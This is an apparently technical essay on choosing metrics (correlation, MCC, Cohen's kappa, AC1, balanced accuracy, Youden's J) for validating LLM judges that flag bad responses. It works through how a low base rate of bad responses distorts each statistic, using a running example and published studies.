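The same detector could have a Spearman correlation of 0.78 on a balanced test set and 0.34 on a set with 5% bad responses. A reader who saw these correlations reported for two detectors would probably conclude that the one with 0.34 was much worse.

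The Pearson column assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution and that people label exactly the worst-scoring share π as bad. The ceiling is then the height of the standard normal curve at the cutoff, divided by √(π(1 − π)). This ceiling peaks at 0.80 when the two classes are equally common (Barbiero, 2024, *Maximal point‐polyserial correlation for non‐normal random distributions*). Other score distributions have different ceilings. If an LLM judge gives nearly all good responses a score close to 0 and nearly all bad ones a score close to 1, the Pearson correlation can approach 1 at any base rate.

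The ceiling is much less of a problem when people give grades instead of yes-or-no labels. With five grades used equally often, the relations in Walz and colleagues imply a ceiling of 0.98 for Spearman and 0.89 for tau-b. Researchers who usually validate judges of general quality may therefore never have noticed the ceiling.

### What to do about the ceiling

*Maximal Correlation Between Normal and Dichotomous Variables* (Gradstein, 1986) advises comparing an observed correlation with its ceiling instead of with 1. For Spearman and tau-b, dividing by the ceiling gives exactly 2·AUC − 1, so reporting AUC is simpler. Readers can also convert a reported correlation to AUC. For example, if a paper reports a Spearman correlation of 0.30 on a set with 5% bad responses, and the scores have few ties, the ceiling is about 0.38. Dividing 0.30 by 0.38 gives about 0.79, so the AUC is about 0.90.

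Fixed rules of thumb for an acceptable correlation don't work when bad responses are rare. Test designers have long correlated right-or-wrong answers to each question with people's total scores, and one textbook recommends keeping questions with correlations between 0.30 and 0.70. Wright (1992), in *Point-biserial Correlations and Item Fits*, objects that this rule removes very easy and very hard questions whatever their quality. Similarly, requiring a Spearman correlation of at least 0.30 would reject a perfect detector if 1% of responses were bad.

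Walz and colleagues point out that a symmetric correlation coefficient, one that stays the same when the two variables are swapped, cannot also equal 1 whenever the scores predict the labels perfectly. Even then, the labels don't determine the scores, because the 950 good responses share one label but can have different scores. Walz and colleagues therefore give up symmetry. Their version of Kendall's τ, which social scientists know as Somers' D, includes only pairs with different human labels in the denominator. For yes-or-no labels, it again equals 2·AUC − 1.

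Dey and Zipunnikov instead treat the label as recording whether a hidden quantity, here how bad the response is, passes a cutoff, and they estimate the score's correlation with that quantity. This requires an assumption about the hidden quantity's distribution that can't be checked from the labels. The relationship between this correlation and AUC also depends on how common positives are. An AUC of 0.8 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 when half the cases are positive, but only 0.4 when 1% are.

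The correlation can arguably be left as it is. McGrath and Meyer (2006), in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, compare it with the difference between the two groups' average scores in within-group standard deviations. A difference of 0.80, which psychologists often call large, corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.37 when the groups are equal in size and 0.11 when one is 2% of the total. They argue that neither measure is better in general, and that the lower correlation reflects how hard it is to predict a rare event. But they add that the sample must then have the same base rate as the population. Adding extra bad responses to a labelled set breaks this condition and raises the correlation without any change to the detector.

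Turning a detector's scores into yes-or-no flags discards information but can raise the correlation. With the right threshold, this raises the perfect detector's Spearman correlation from 0.38 to 1.00, because the flags don't rank responses that people gave the same label. The detector in the running example flags 78 responses, and these flags have a Spearman correlation of 0.62 with the labels. If its scores have no ties, their Spearman correlation with the labels can't exceed 0.38. A correlation for scores therefore can't be compared with a correlation for flags, even if both use the same labels.

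### Five coefficients that are one number

Once both sides are yes or no, the choice between correlation coefficients disappears. Rao and Callison-Burch set out the classical proof that Pearson, Spearman, tau-b, phi and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) are then always equal. With bad and flagged coded as 1, and good and unflagged as 0, the Pearson formula reduces to:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

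Phi and MCC are two names for this expression. In the running example, its value is (40 × 912 − 38 × 10)/√(78 × 50 × 950 × 922) = 0.62.

Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks. The 922 unflagged responses all get the average rank 461.5, and the 78 flagged ones all get 961.5. When ranked by the human labels, the good responses all get 475.5 and the bad ones 975.5. Each set of ranks is a stretched and shifted version of the original zeros and ones. Stretching and shifting don't change Pearson, so Spearman and Pearson are equal here.

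For tau-b, a concordant pair consists of a true positive and a true negative, so there are 40 × 912 = 36,480 concordant pairs. A discordant pair consists of a false positive and a false negative, so there are 38 × 10 = 380. The human labels differ within 50 × 950 pairs, and the detector's labels differ within 78 × 922. The MCC formula uses the same numbers, so tau-b is also 0.62.

A paper that lists Pearson, Spearman, Kendall and MCC for yes-or-no verdicts therefore reports one result four times. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the repetition looks like corroborating evidence. If the listed values differ, some verdicts may have taken a third value such as "cannot assess", or the software may have computed Kendall's τ without correcting for ties, which would give 0.07 in the example.

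### The ceiling for flags

MCC also cannot reach 1 when the flagged rate differs from the base rate, as *smartcor* (2026), a paper on choosing correlation methods, notes. If a detector flags 78 responses when only 50 are bad, it can at best catch all 50 and raise 28 false alarms, which gives an MCC of 0.79.

Rescaling seems wrong for a detector of bad responses, though some researchers would divide 0.62 by the ceiling of 0.79 and report 0.78. A graded score has a ceiling because of harmless differences between good responses, which a threshold can ignore. But the ceiling on flags comes from 28 unavoidable false alarms that someone has to read, and rescaling would remove the penalty for flagging too much.

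MCC is undefined when the detector's outputs or the human labels are all the same. For example, a detector that never flags anything has TP = FP = 0, so the formula becomes 0/0. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) replaces the zeros with a tiny number and lets it shrink toward zero, which gives an MCC of 0.

The human labels can also be constant, which happens often when bad responses are rare. Suppose a developer computes MCC separately for each topic, using 50 labelled responses each time. If 1% of responses are bad, about 61% of the topics will contain no bad response. On such a topic, under Chicco and Jurman's conventions, a detector gets an MCC of 1 if it flags nothing, because every verdict is correct, and 0 if it raises a single false alarm. An average over topics would mostly reflect these jumps between 0 and 1, so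 it is better to pool the responses from all topics before computing MCC.

### The case for MCC on imbalanced data

Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 for all yes-or-no classification, mainly because MCC is high only if the classifier gets most of the positives and most of the negatives right. In one of their examples, 91 of 100 people are sick, and a classifier calls 99 of them sick, including all nine who are healthy. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03. An LLM judge that flags nearly every response in a labelled set of mostly bad responses would get similar scores.

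They also compared five classifiers on data from 62 people, 40 of whom had colon cancer. The classifier with the highest F1 (0.87) recognised 92% of the cancer cases but only 52% of the healthy people. The one with the highest MCC (0.55) recognised 85% of the cancer cases and 69% of the healthy people. The choice of statistic can therefore change which classifier ranks first, although these scores are rough because each test set held only about a dozen people.

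Unlike F1, MCC doesn't depend on which class is treated as positive. Chicco and Jurman repeated their recommendation for a wider audience in *An Invitation to Greater Use of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2022).

MCC's advantage over F1 is much smaller when the bad responses are rare and form the positive class. Baygin and colleagues kept a classifier at 90 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, and varied only the number of true negatives. F1 was 0.900 throughout. MCC was −0.100 with no true negatives, 0.809 with 100 and 0.899 with 10,000. As true negatives accumulate, MCC approaches the square root of precision times recall, which is usually close to F1. In the running example, MCC and F1 differ by less than 0.01. MCC also added little to F1 in Chicco and Jurman's own example with a rare positive class. The classifier found 2 of 11 sick people and raised one false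 alarm, for an F1 of 0.29 and an MCC of 0.31. Both were a clear improvement on accuracy, which was 0.90.

### The objection that MCC moves with the base rate

Chicco and Jurman describe MCC as "unaffected by the unbalanced datasets issue". It does expose classifiers that ignore one class. But it also changes with the base rate when recall and specificity stay the same. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) rewrites MCC in a form that shows why. With q for the flagged rate:

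MCC = (recall + specificity − 1) · √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

Only the second factor depends on the base rate. As bad responses become rarer, π approaches zero, but false alarms keep q above zero. The detector in the running example, with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96, has an MCC of 0.77 when half of the responses are bad, 0.62 at 5%, 0.36 at 1% and 0.12 at 0.1%. Baygin and colleagues found a proportionally larger fall, from 0.704 to 0.074, for a classifier with a specificity of 0.90.

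Much of the disagreement arises because "works on imbalanced data" can mean either that a metric is reliable within one imbalanced dataset or that its values can be compared between datasets with different base rates. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) calls MCC reliable on imbalanced datasets but warns that its dependence on the base rate hinders comparisons between datasets. A developer can therefore use MCC to compare detectors on one labelled set, but not to compare a result from an enriched set with one from real use.

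The second factor matters even on one labelled set. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* points out that if two systems have the same sum of error rates, the one whose decisions are split less evenly between yes and no gets the higher MCC. Suppose a second detector catches 48 of the 50 bad responses and raises 190 false alarms. Recall plus specificity is 1.76 for both detectors, but MCC is 0.62 for the first and 0.39 for the second. The second misses 8 fewer bad responses and raises 152 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for anyone who considers a missed bad response worse than 19 false alarms. The paper recommends stating the cost of each error and reporting the expected cost, which lets readers see the trade-off and disagree with it.

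Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, objects that the threshold with the highest MCC moves towards never flagging as the event becomes rarer. For example, suppose a detector has an AUC of 0.95 and its scores are normally distributed, with the same spread for good and bad responses. At the threshold with the highest MCC, it catches 88% of the bad responses when half of all responses are bad, 58% when 5% are, 37% when 1% are and 16% when 0.1% are.

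Whether this is a fault depends on how much harm a missed case does. If each missed bad response and each false alarm does a fixed amount of harm, the threshold should become stricter as bad responses get rarer, because a larger share of the flags are false. Nikolopoulos acknowledges this, but argues that in areas such as financial supervision a miss does more harm as the event becomes rarer. That seems less convincing for LLM responses, since a piece of dangerous medical advice does the same harm however many other responses are bad. Still, a developer who wants to catch most of the dangerous responses shouldn't use MCC to choose the threshold.

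Verbal labels for MCC values have the same weakness as other fixed rules. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Machine Translation Metrics* (Moghe, Sherborne and colleagues, 2022) tested whether nine programs that score translations could predict when a translation would make a later task, such as question answering, fail. The study used MCC because the share of failures varied between tasks and languages. The programs' average MCCs ranged from 0.01 to 0.26, and the study called them all negligible because they were below 0.3. By that rule, the detector in the running example would also be negligible at a base rate of 0.1%. Only 2% of its flags would be correct, which supports the label. But a reviewer who read only the flagged responses, about 4% of the total, would find 80% of the bad ones.

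### Finding error-free translations at WMT 2026

The new yes-or-no task at WMT in 2026 uses MCC for its official ranking. The task is to find translations that people can publish without checking them. The organisers derive the correct answers from human annotations of segments that are usually several sentences long. Programs entered in the tasks on marking errors or predicting quality scores also take part unless their developers opt out, and the organisers convert these programs' output into yes-or-no answers.

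MCC suits this task in some ways. Error-free segments could be the majority in some languages and rare in others, and in either case a program that always gives the same answer gets no credit. Within one language pair, all programs that submit answers for the full set have the same base rate, so the ranking is fair in that respect. Comparing scores across the 21 language pairs, which range from Czech–German to English–Northern Sámi, is riskier because their base rates could differ. A program with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would have an MCC of 0.70 if half of the segments were error-free, but 0.56 if only 10% were.

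MCC is a weaker guide to which program is safe to use without human checks. Suppose 500 of 1,000 segments are error-free. One program approves 400 of these and 50 of the faulty ones, while another approves 450 and 100. Both have an MCC of 0.70, but a publisher who relied on the second would print twice as many faulty translations.

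## Cohen's kappa and other corrections for chance agreement

A program that flagged 78 of the 1,000 responses at random would still match most of the human labels, because most responses are good and most would get no flag. Cohen's kappa measures how far a detector's agreement with the labels exceeds this chance level:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

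Observed agreement is the accuracy, 0.952 in the running example. Expected agreement is what the accuracy would be if the base rate (0.05) and flagged rate (0.078) stayed the same but the flags were unrelated to the labels. The detector and the people would then both call a response bad with probability 0.05 × 0.078 = 0.004, and both call it good with probability 0.95 × 0.922 = 0.876. These add up to 0.880, so kappa is (0.952 − 0.880)/(1 − 0.880) = 0.072/0.120 = 0.60. Out of 1,000 responses, random flags would match about 880 labels. The detector matches 72 more, which is 60% of the 120 that random flags would get wrong.

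A program that never flags anything has an expected agreement of 0.95, the same as its accuracy, so its kappa is 0. A program that flags everything also has a kappa of 0. Kappa is negative when a detector agrees with people less often than random flags would.

### The gap between kappa and MCC

Kappa is closely related to MCC, the correlation between flags and labels. Let A be the number of bad responses times the number of unflagged ones (50 × 922), and B the number of flagged responses times the number of good ones (78 × 950). Then:

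kappa = 2(TP·TN − FP·FN) / (A + B)

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √(A·B)

Kappa is never further from zero than MCC, because the average of two positive numbers is never smaller than the square root of their product. Rao and Callison-Burch show that the two metrics are equal only when both are zero or when A = B, which happens when the flagged rate equals the base rate. They therefore use the gap between kappa and MCC as a measure of how far the judge's flagged rate is from the human one.

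Here are three detectors on the same 1,000 responses, 50 of them bad:

| Flagged | True positives | False positives | MCC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 | 40 | 38 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 238 | 48 | 190 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.32 |

The gap between MCC and kappa is 0.12 both for the detector that flags 238 responses, which is too many, and for the one that flags 10, which is too few. The gap also depends on how good the detector is. Random flags give an MCC and a kappa of about zero at any flagged rate, so they show almost no gap. Comparing the flagged rate with the base rate is simpler and shows whether the detector flags too many or too few responses.

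When bad responses are rare, kappa is also close to F1. True negatives then far outnumber the other three counts, so the numerator of kappa is roughly 2·TP·TN and the denominator roughly TN·(2TP + FP + FN). TN cancels, which leaves the formula for F1. In the running example, kappa is 0.60 and F1 is 0.625.

### High agreement with a low kappa

Two raters can agree on almost every case and still have a low kappa, a result that Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990), in *High agreement but low Kappa*, treated as a paradox. The three sets below have 1,000 responses each and the same raw agreement:

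| Base rate | TP | FP | FN | TN | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 25 | 25 | 475 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 925 | 0.95 | 0.905 | 0.47 |
| 2.5% | 0 | 25 | 25 | 950 | 0.95 | 0.951 | −0.03 |

The last row has the same proportions as a textbook example in *Reliability and measurement error*, in which two radiologists each call 5 of 200 X-rays abnormal. They agree on 95% of the X-rays, even though they never call the same one abnormal.

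This is hardly a paradox for a detector of bad responses. Recall is 0.95 in the first row, 0.50 in the second and 0 in the third, so kappa should fall, and raw agreement doesn't show this decline. A more serious objection is that kappa also falls when only the base rate changes and recall and specificity stay the same. At a base rate of 1%, the detector in the running example would have a kappa of 0.27.

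### Alpha, PABAK and AC1

Several other coefficients have the same form as kappa but estimate chance agreement differently.

Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. To estimate chance agreement, kappa uses the detector's and the people's separate rates of calling responses bad, while alpha uses the average of the two rates for both. Alpha also works for more than two raters and for graded scores. With two raters and yes-or-no labels, it differs from an older coefficient, Scott's pi, only by a small correction that hardly matters for 1,000 responses.

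PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement at 0.5, as if both labels were equally common. For yes-or-no labels it equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it is just accuracy on a different scale.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa. Its expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the base rate and the flagged rate. This is at most 0.5 and falls towards zero as one class becomes rare, while kappa's expected agreement rises towards 1.

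| | Expected agreement, example detector | Example detector | Never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.880 | 0.601 | 0 |
| Alpha | 0.880 | 0.600 | −0.025 |
| PABAK | 0.500 | 0.904 | 0.900 |
| AC1 | 0.120 | 0.945 | 0.947 |

AC1 is slightly higher for the program that never flags anything than for the detector that finds 40 of the 50 bad responses. PABAK is only 0.004 higher for the detector. Alpha, by contrast, is just below zero for the program, because the program's flagged rate differs from the base rate. On the three sets with 95% agreement, AC1 would be 0.90, 0.94 and 0.95, rising as recall falls from 0.95 to 0. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* found the same pattern. When raters agreed on only one of the two classes, AC1 stayed very close to raw agreement while kappa was negative.

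A developer needs a statistic that exposes a detector that never flags anything, and AC1 and PABAK don't do this when bad responses are rare. There is still a reasonable argument for AC1. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* reports Gwet's objection that kappa calculates chance agreement from all the ratings, though raters presumably guess on only some of them. For example, two careful doctors who both find 95% of patients healthy have mostly not agreed by luck, and *High Agreement and High Prevalence* favours AC1 for such cases. But a detector that never flags isn't guessing either, even though it ignores the responses. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of ratings of city streets, recommends PABAK only in addition to kappa, because PABAK ignores differences in how common a feature is.

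Alpha or kappa can also be low because the data contain too few cases of one class. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether LLM judges reach the same verdict on an answer in English and in five translations. On 300 answers to requests for advice or automated decisions, Command-A's verdicts on whether the answer was a refusal agreed across languages 99.89% of the time, but their alpha was 0.00. Both figures are consistent with one of the 1,800 verdicts differing from the rest. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on whether the answers were safe had lower raw agreement (80%) but a much higher alpha (0.58).

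Command-A found almost no refusals in the set, so we can't tell from this set whether it would recognise refusals consistently, and its alpha of 0.00 doesn't mean that it is erratic. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict every time, so its alpha was undefined. Vishnubhotla and colleagues report raw agreement beside alpha because of such cases. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend giving the counts and marking the coefficient as not applicable when all the labels are the same.

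### Four positions on kappa for LLM judges

Recent papers disagree about whether kappa is suitable for validating LLM judges. Two of them draw opposite conclusions from the fact that one class is much more common than the other.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) used kappa to compare three LLM judges with human labels. Two people and the three judges answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply validated a delusion, about each of 64 chatbot replies to messages written as if by people with psychosis. They expected mostly "no" answers and preferred kappa to F1 because kappa "handles class imbalance in a robust manner". Compared with the human consensus, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three judges had a kappa of 0.74.

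A detector that always gives the same answer has a kappa of 0, whichever answer is more common, whereas always answering "yes" gives a high F1 if "yes" is common. Where "yes" is rare, kappa and F1 for "yes" are nearly the same, so the choice between them makes little difference. Kappa is not comparable between questions, however. The majority vote had a kappa of 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help and 0.34 on whether it embellished a delusion. Reese and colleagues suggest that the second kappa is lower because embellishment is harder to define, which is plausible, but a lower share of embellishing replies would also reduce kappa.

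Pooling the questions can also inflate kappa. Suppose the right answer is "yes" for 90 of 100 replies on one question and for 10 of 100 on another. A judge that always answers "yes" on the first question and "no" on the second has a kappa of 0 on each. Pooling the 200 answers gives an observed agreement of 0.90 and an expected agreement of 0.50, so kappa is 0.80. The results for single questions in the psychosis study are therefore more informative than the overall kappas.

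Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, studied whether LLM judges favour answers that merely look well cited. Two annotators first checked the pairs of answers used in the tests. On 200 pairs meant to be equally good, they agreed 92% of the time, with a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.918. That is agreement on 184 pairs. Both annotators called 183 pairs equivalent, so they agreed on only one of the other 17. The paper left out kappa because the labels were imbalanced, but the published figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.1.

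Zhao and colleagues needed this set to show that most of the pairs were equivalent, and the count of 183 supports this directly despite the low kappa. But an AC1 of 0.918 could lead a reader to think that the annotators could also identify the exceptions, which they could not. The paper's main claim rests on a different set of 100 pairs, in which one answer was moderately better. The paper doesn't report kappa for that set, but it would have been exactly 1, because the annotators agreed on all 100 pairs and used more than one label.

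Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting kappa alongside accuracy, together with the four counts or at least precision and recall. If a paper gives the counts, readers can work out kappa themselves. Kappa is more useful when a paper omits the counts, because accuracy, kappa and the base rate together usually determine all four. In the running example, an accuracy of 0.952 and a kappa of 0.60 imply an expected agreement of 0.880. With a base rate of 5%, the flagged rate must then be about 7.8%. The share of true positives is (0.952 + 0.05 + 0.078 − 1)/2 = 0.04, or 40 in 1,000, and the other counts follow. This method fails only when exactly half of the responses are bad, because expected agreement is then 0.5 at any flagged rate.

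Collot and colleagues reject kappa and prefer balanced accuracy. They say that kappa measures consistency between raters, while a judge should be correct, and that correcting for chance is "irrelevant when the ground truth is known". Similarly, according to *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, epidemiologists use sensitivity, specificity and predictive values when they have a gold standard, and commonly use kappa when they don't.

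The first half of this argument is right about the formula, because kappa treats the detector and the human labelers the same way and so doesn't change if false positives and false negatives are swapped. The second half is weaker, because a program that never flags a response has an accuracy of 0.95 in the running example even if every human label is correct. Readers therefore still need to know what a useless program would score.

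Their other objection, that kappa can fall sharply when one class is rare, is stronger, and their own example shows that the choice of metric matters. Judge A found more of the policy violations than Judge B but raised more false alarms. The counts give kappas of 0.38 for A and 0.42 for B, while MCC is almost equal, at 0.43 and 0.42. Kappa favours B because A flags more than twice as many responses as there are violations. Collot and colleagues prefer A, and many safety teams would gladly accept its four extra false alarms for each extra violation found.

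### Raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison of raw agreement with kappa for LLM judges, covering 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where people and judges choose the better of two chatbot answers or call a tie, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, and 10 on RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one.

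Norman and colleagues explain the large gap on MT-Bench by its balanced labels, which they say raise the agreement expected by chance. In fact, balance lowers it. Three equally common labels give an expected agreement of 1/3, as they note themselves, and two give 1/2. The best judge on MT-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. Solving the kappa formula for expected agreement gives:

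(0.849 − 0.511) / (1 − 0.511) = 0.69

With two classes, this value would occur only if people and the judge each chose the same one of the two labels about 81% of the time. If the agreement expected by chance were 1/3, a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77.

The raw agreement of 0.849 and the kappa of 0.511 probably cover different sets of pairs. Norman and colleagues exclude pairs that people called ties from raw agreement, but seem to include them in kappa. Suppose people call 15.5% of pairs ties and split the rest evenly between the two answers, while the judge never calls a tie and chooses each answer half the time. If the judge is right on 84.9% of the pairs without ties, it is right on 71.7% of all pairs. Agreement expected by chance is 42.3%, so kappa is 0.51. Including ties and correcting for chance could therefore explain most of the gap between the two figures.

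Some of the JudgeBench figures are also inconsistent with each other. Gemini's raw agreement of 0.964 and kappa of 0.841 imply an expected agreement of 0.77, while Claude Opus 4.6's 0.956 and 0.875 imply 0.65. Two judges that both match over 95% of the same two-class labels must choose each label at similar rates, so their expected agreement should be nearly the same. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is therefore poor evidence of how much raw agreement overstates a judge's ability.

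Other results in the study don't depend on the gap. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, so its good result on preferences did not carry over to correctness. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly identical verdicts when it judged the same MT-Bench pairs again, with an alpha of 0.992, but it had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges, and its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29. Collot and colleagues' distinction between consistency and correctness matters here, although in this case kappa against the labels reveals the problem.

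The study also includes an example of a degenerate kappa. The standard way of loading RewardBench puts the preferred answer first in every pair, so all the human labels are identical and every judge gets a kappa of 0.000. After Norman and colleagues randomised the order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

### Why "substantial agreement" depends on the base rate

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale by Landis and Koch. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the boundaries were arbitrary but still recommended them as a guideline. Reese and colleagues use nearly the same scale when they call Gemini's 0.75 "substantial" and Kimi's 0.56 "moderate".

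The detector in the running example, with a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96 throughout, would get five different kappas and four different labels:

| Base rate | Kappa | Landis and Koch label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.76 | Substantial |
| 10% | 0.71 | Substantial |
| 5% | 0.60 | Moderate |
| 1% | 0.27 | Fair |
| 0.1% | 0.04 | Slight |

A developer who requires "substantial" agreement would accept this detector on a test set with 10% bad responses and reject it on one with 5%. *Effect of "Prevalence" on Kappa* recommends balancing the two classes when planning a reliability study, because imbalance lowers kappa. That is sensible for comparing raters on one set, but a developer who adds bad responses to a labelled set can't use the resulting agreement label to describe the detector's performance on real traffic.

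The Landis and Koch scale is even less suitable for AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values aren't comparable. The program that never flags anything has an AC1 of 0.947, which on this scale would be "almost perfect" agreement with the people who found 50 bad responses.

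## Balanced accuracy, Youden's J and estimating how often responses are bad

Precision, F1, MCC and kappa all fall as bad responses become rarer, even if recall and specificity stay the same. Two other statistics don't, because they use nothing except recall and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

J = recall + specificity − 1 = recall − false-positive rate (FPR)

The statistician William Youden proposed J for diagnostic tests in 1950. The detector in the running example has a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96, so its balanced accuracy is 0.88 and its J is 0.76. J is twice the balanced accuracy, minus one, so the two statistics always rank detectors identically. Neither changes if the good responses become the positive class. A program that never flags, flags everything or flags at random has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a J of 0 at any base rate.

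Subtracting the false-positive rate removes the credit a detector gets for flagging indiscriminately. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, inserted errors into correct records of AI agents working with patient files and asked six LLM judges to flag the faulty records. Some errors, such as a skipped laboratory check, left the agent's final answer unchanged. Judges that saw only the final answer flagged about 55% of the records with these errors but also 56% of the correct ones, so J was −0.01. When they could also see the agent's actions and the database's responses, J rose to 0.81.

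F1 can hide the same problem. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) reports balanced accuracies between 0.45 and 0.71 for 15 models that looked for errors in clinical notes, although their F1 scores suggested moderate ability. Gemma 3 4B had a recall of 94.2% and a specificity of 7.2%, for a balanced accuracy of 0.51. If half of the notes contained errors, its F1 would still be 0.66.

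### How a detector shrinks the difference between two models

Developers often run a detector on two models' responses to find out which model fails less. The flagged rate for each model is the denominator of the precision formula, rearranged here to bring out J:

flagged rate = recall·π + FPR·(1 − π) = FPR + J·π

For the detector in the example, the flagged rate is 0.04 + 0.76π. Suppose an old model fails 5% of the time and a new one 1%. The detector flags 7.8% of the old model's responses and 4.8% of the new one's. The false-positive rate cancels when we subtract the two rates, so the true difference of 4 percentage points appears as 4 × 0.76 = 3.04 points.

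The relative improvement shrinks much more. Failures fell by 80%, but flags fell by only 39%, because most of the new model's flags are false alarms.

### The argument for choosing a judge by J

Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, use this formula to argue that developers should choose LLM judges by balanced accuracy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers use judges mainly to compare how often different models misbehave, so a good judge is one that preserves the differences between models.
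2. A judge multiplies every true difference by J, so a higher J gives a stronger signal.
3. Labelled sets are usually imbalanced, and their base rates vary. The statistic used to choose a judge should therefore not depend on the base rate. It should also treat the two classes alike, since mistakes on either class distort the flagged rate.
4. Accuracy, precision, F1 and macro-F1 all depend on the base rate. Recall and specificity don't, but one judge may have the better recall and another the better specificity, so developers need to combine them.

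They recommend reporting balanced accuracy instead of J only because people find a scale from 0 to 1 more familiar.

Two of their examples, each with 1,000 responses, show how much the choice of statistic can matter. The first is the comparison of two safety-policy judges discussed earlier. The F1 scores in the second example and the MCCs in both are calculated from the published counts.

| | Judge A, 8.3% bad | Judge B, 8.3% bad | Judge A, 20% bad | Judge B, 20% bad |
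|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| MCC | 0.427 | 0.423 | 0.353 | 0.408 |

At the 8.3% base rate, Judge B scores higher on F1 as well as accuracy, while Judge A scores higher on balanced accuracy. Collot and colleagues consider A the right choice in both examples.

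They also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges, each with a random recall and false-positive rate. The judges ranked five models whose true violation rates lay between 1% and 50%. The best judge was the one whose flagged rates put the most pairs of models in the right order.

| Statistic used to choose | Chose the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 75.2% | 0.033 |
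| Macro-F1 | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Choosing by accuracy doubled the loss, and choosing by F1 nearly tripled it. Accuracy did worst of all when violations were very rare in the labelled set. In further simulations, larger labelled sets helped every statistic, but the benefit largely levelled off after 1,000 to 2,000 labels.

However, the simulated judges are not much like the ones developers choose between. The simulation drew recall and the false-positive rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, so half of the judges were worse than random. It also left out MCC, which is the more interesting metric to compare against.

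### What the argument leaves out

The second step of the argument is correct about average flagged rates, but it ignores sampling noise. With n responses from each model, the standard error of a flagged rate f is √(f(1 − f)/n). A judge can have a high J and still be bad at detecting a small difference if it flags so many responses that the noise grows too. The ability to detect a small difference depends on:

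J / √(f(1 − f))

On any one labelled set, this is proportional to MCC, so the two judges at the 8.3% base rate are almost tied. Judge B would need only about 2% more responses than Judge A to detect the same small difference. In the second example, Judge A has slightly higher balanced accuracy, but Judge B is clearly better for comparing models because its signal is only a little weaker and it raises no false alarms.

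The difference can be much larger. An earlier variant of the running example catches 48 of the 50 bad responses and raises 190 false alarms, which gives it the same J as the original detector, 0.76. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 5% to 1% at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 1,000 responses from each model with the original detector, about 2,900 with the variant and about 280 with perfect labels.

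There is still a good argument for J when the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Running an LLM judge is cheap, so a developer can often reduce sampling noise by collecting more responses, but that doesn't correct for differing error rates. If the judge wrongly flags 1% more of one model's good responses, the measured difference between the models combines this false difference with J times the true difference. A higher J makes the true difference larger relative to the false one. However, a judge that rarely raises false alarms probably also has less room for its false-positive rate to vary.

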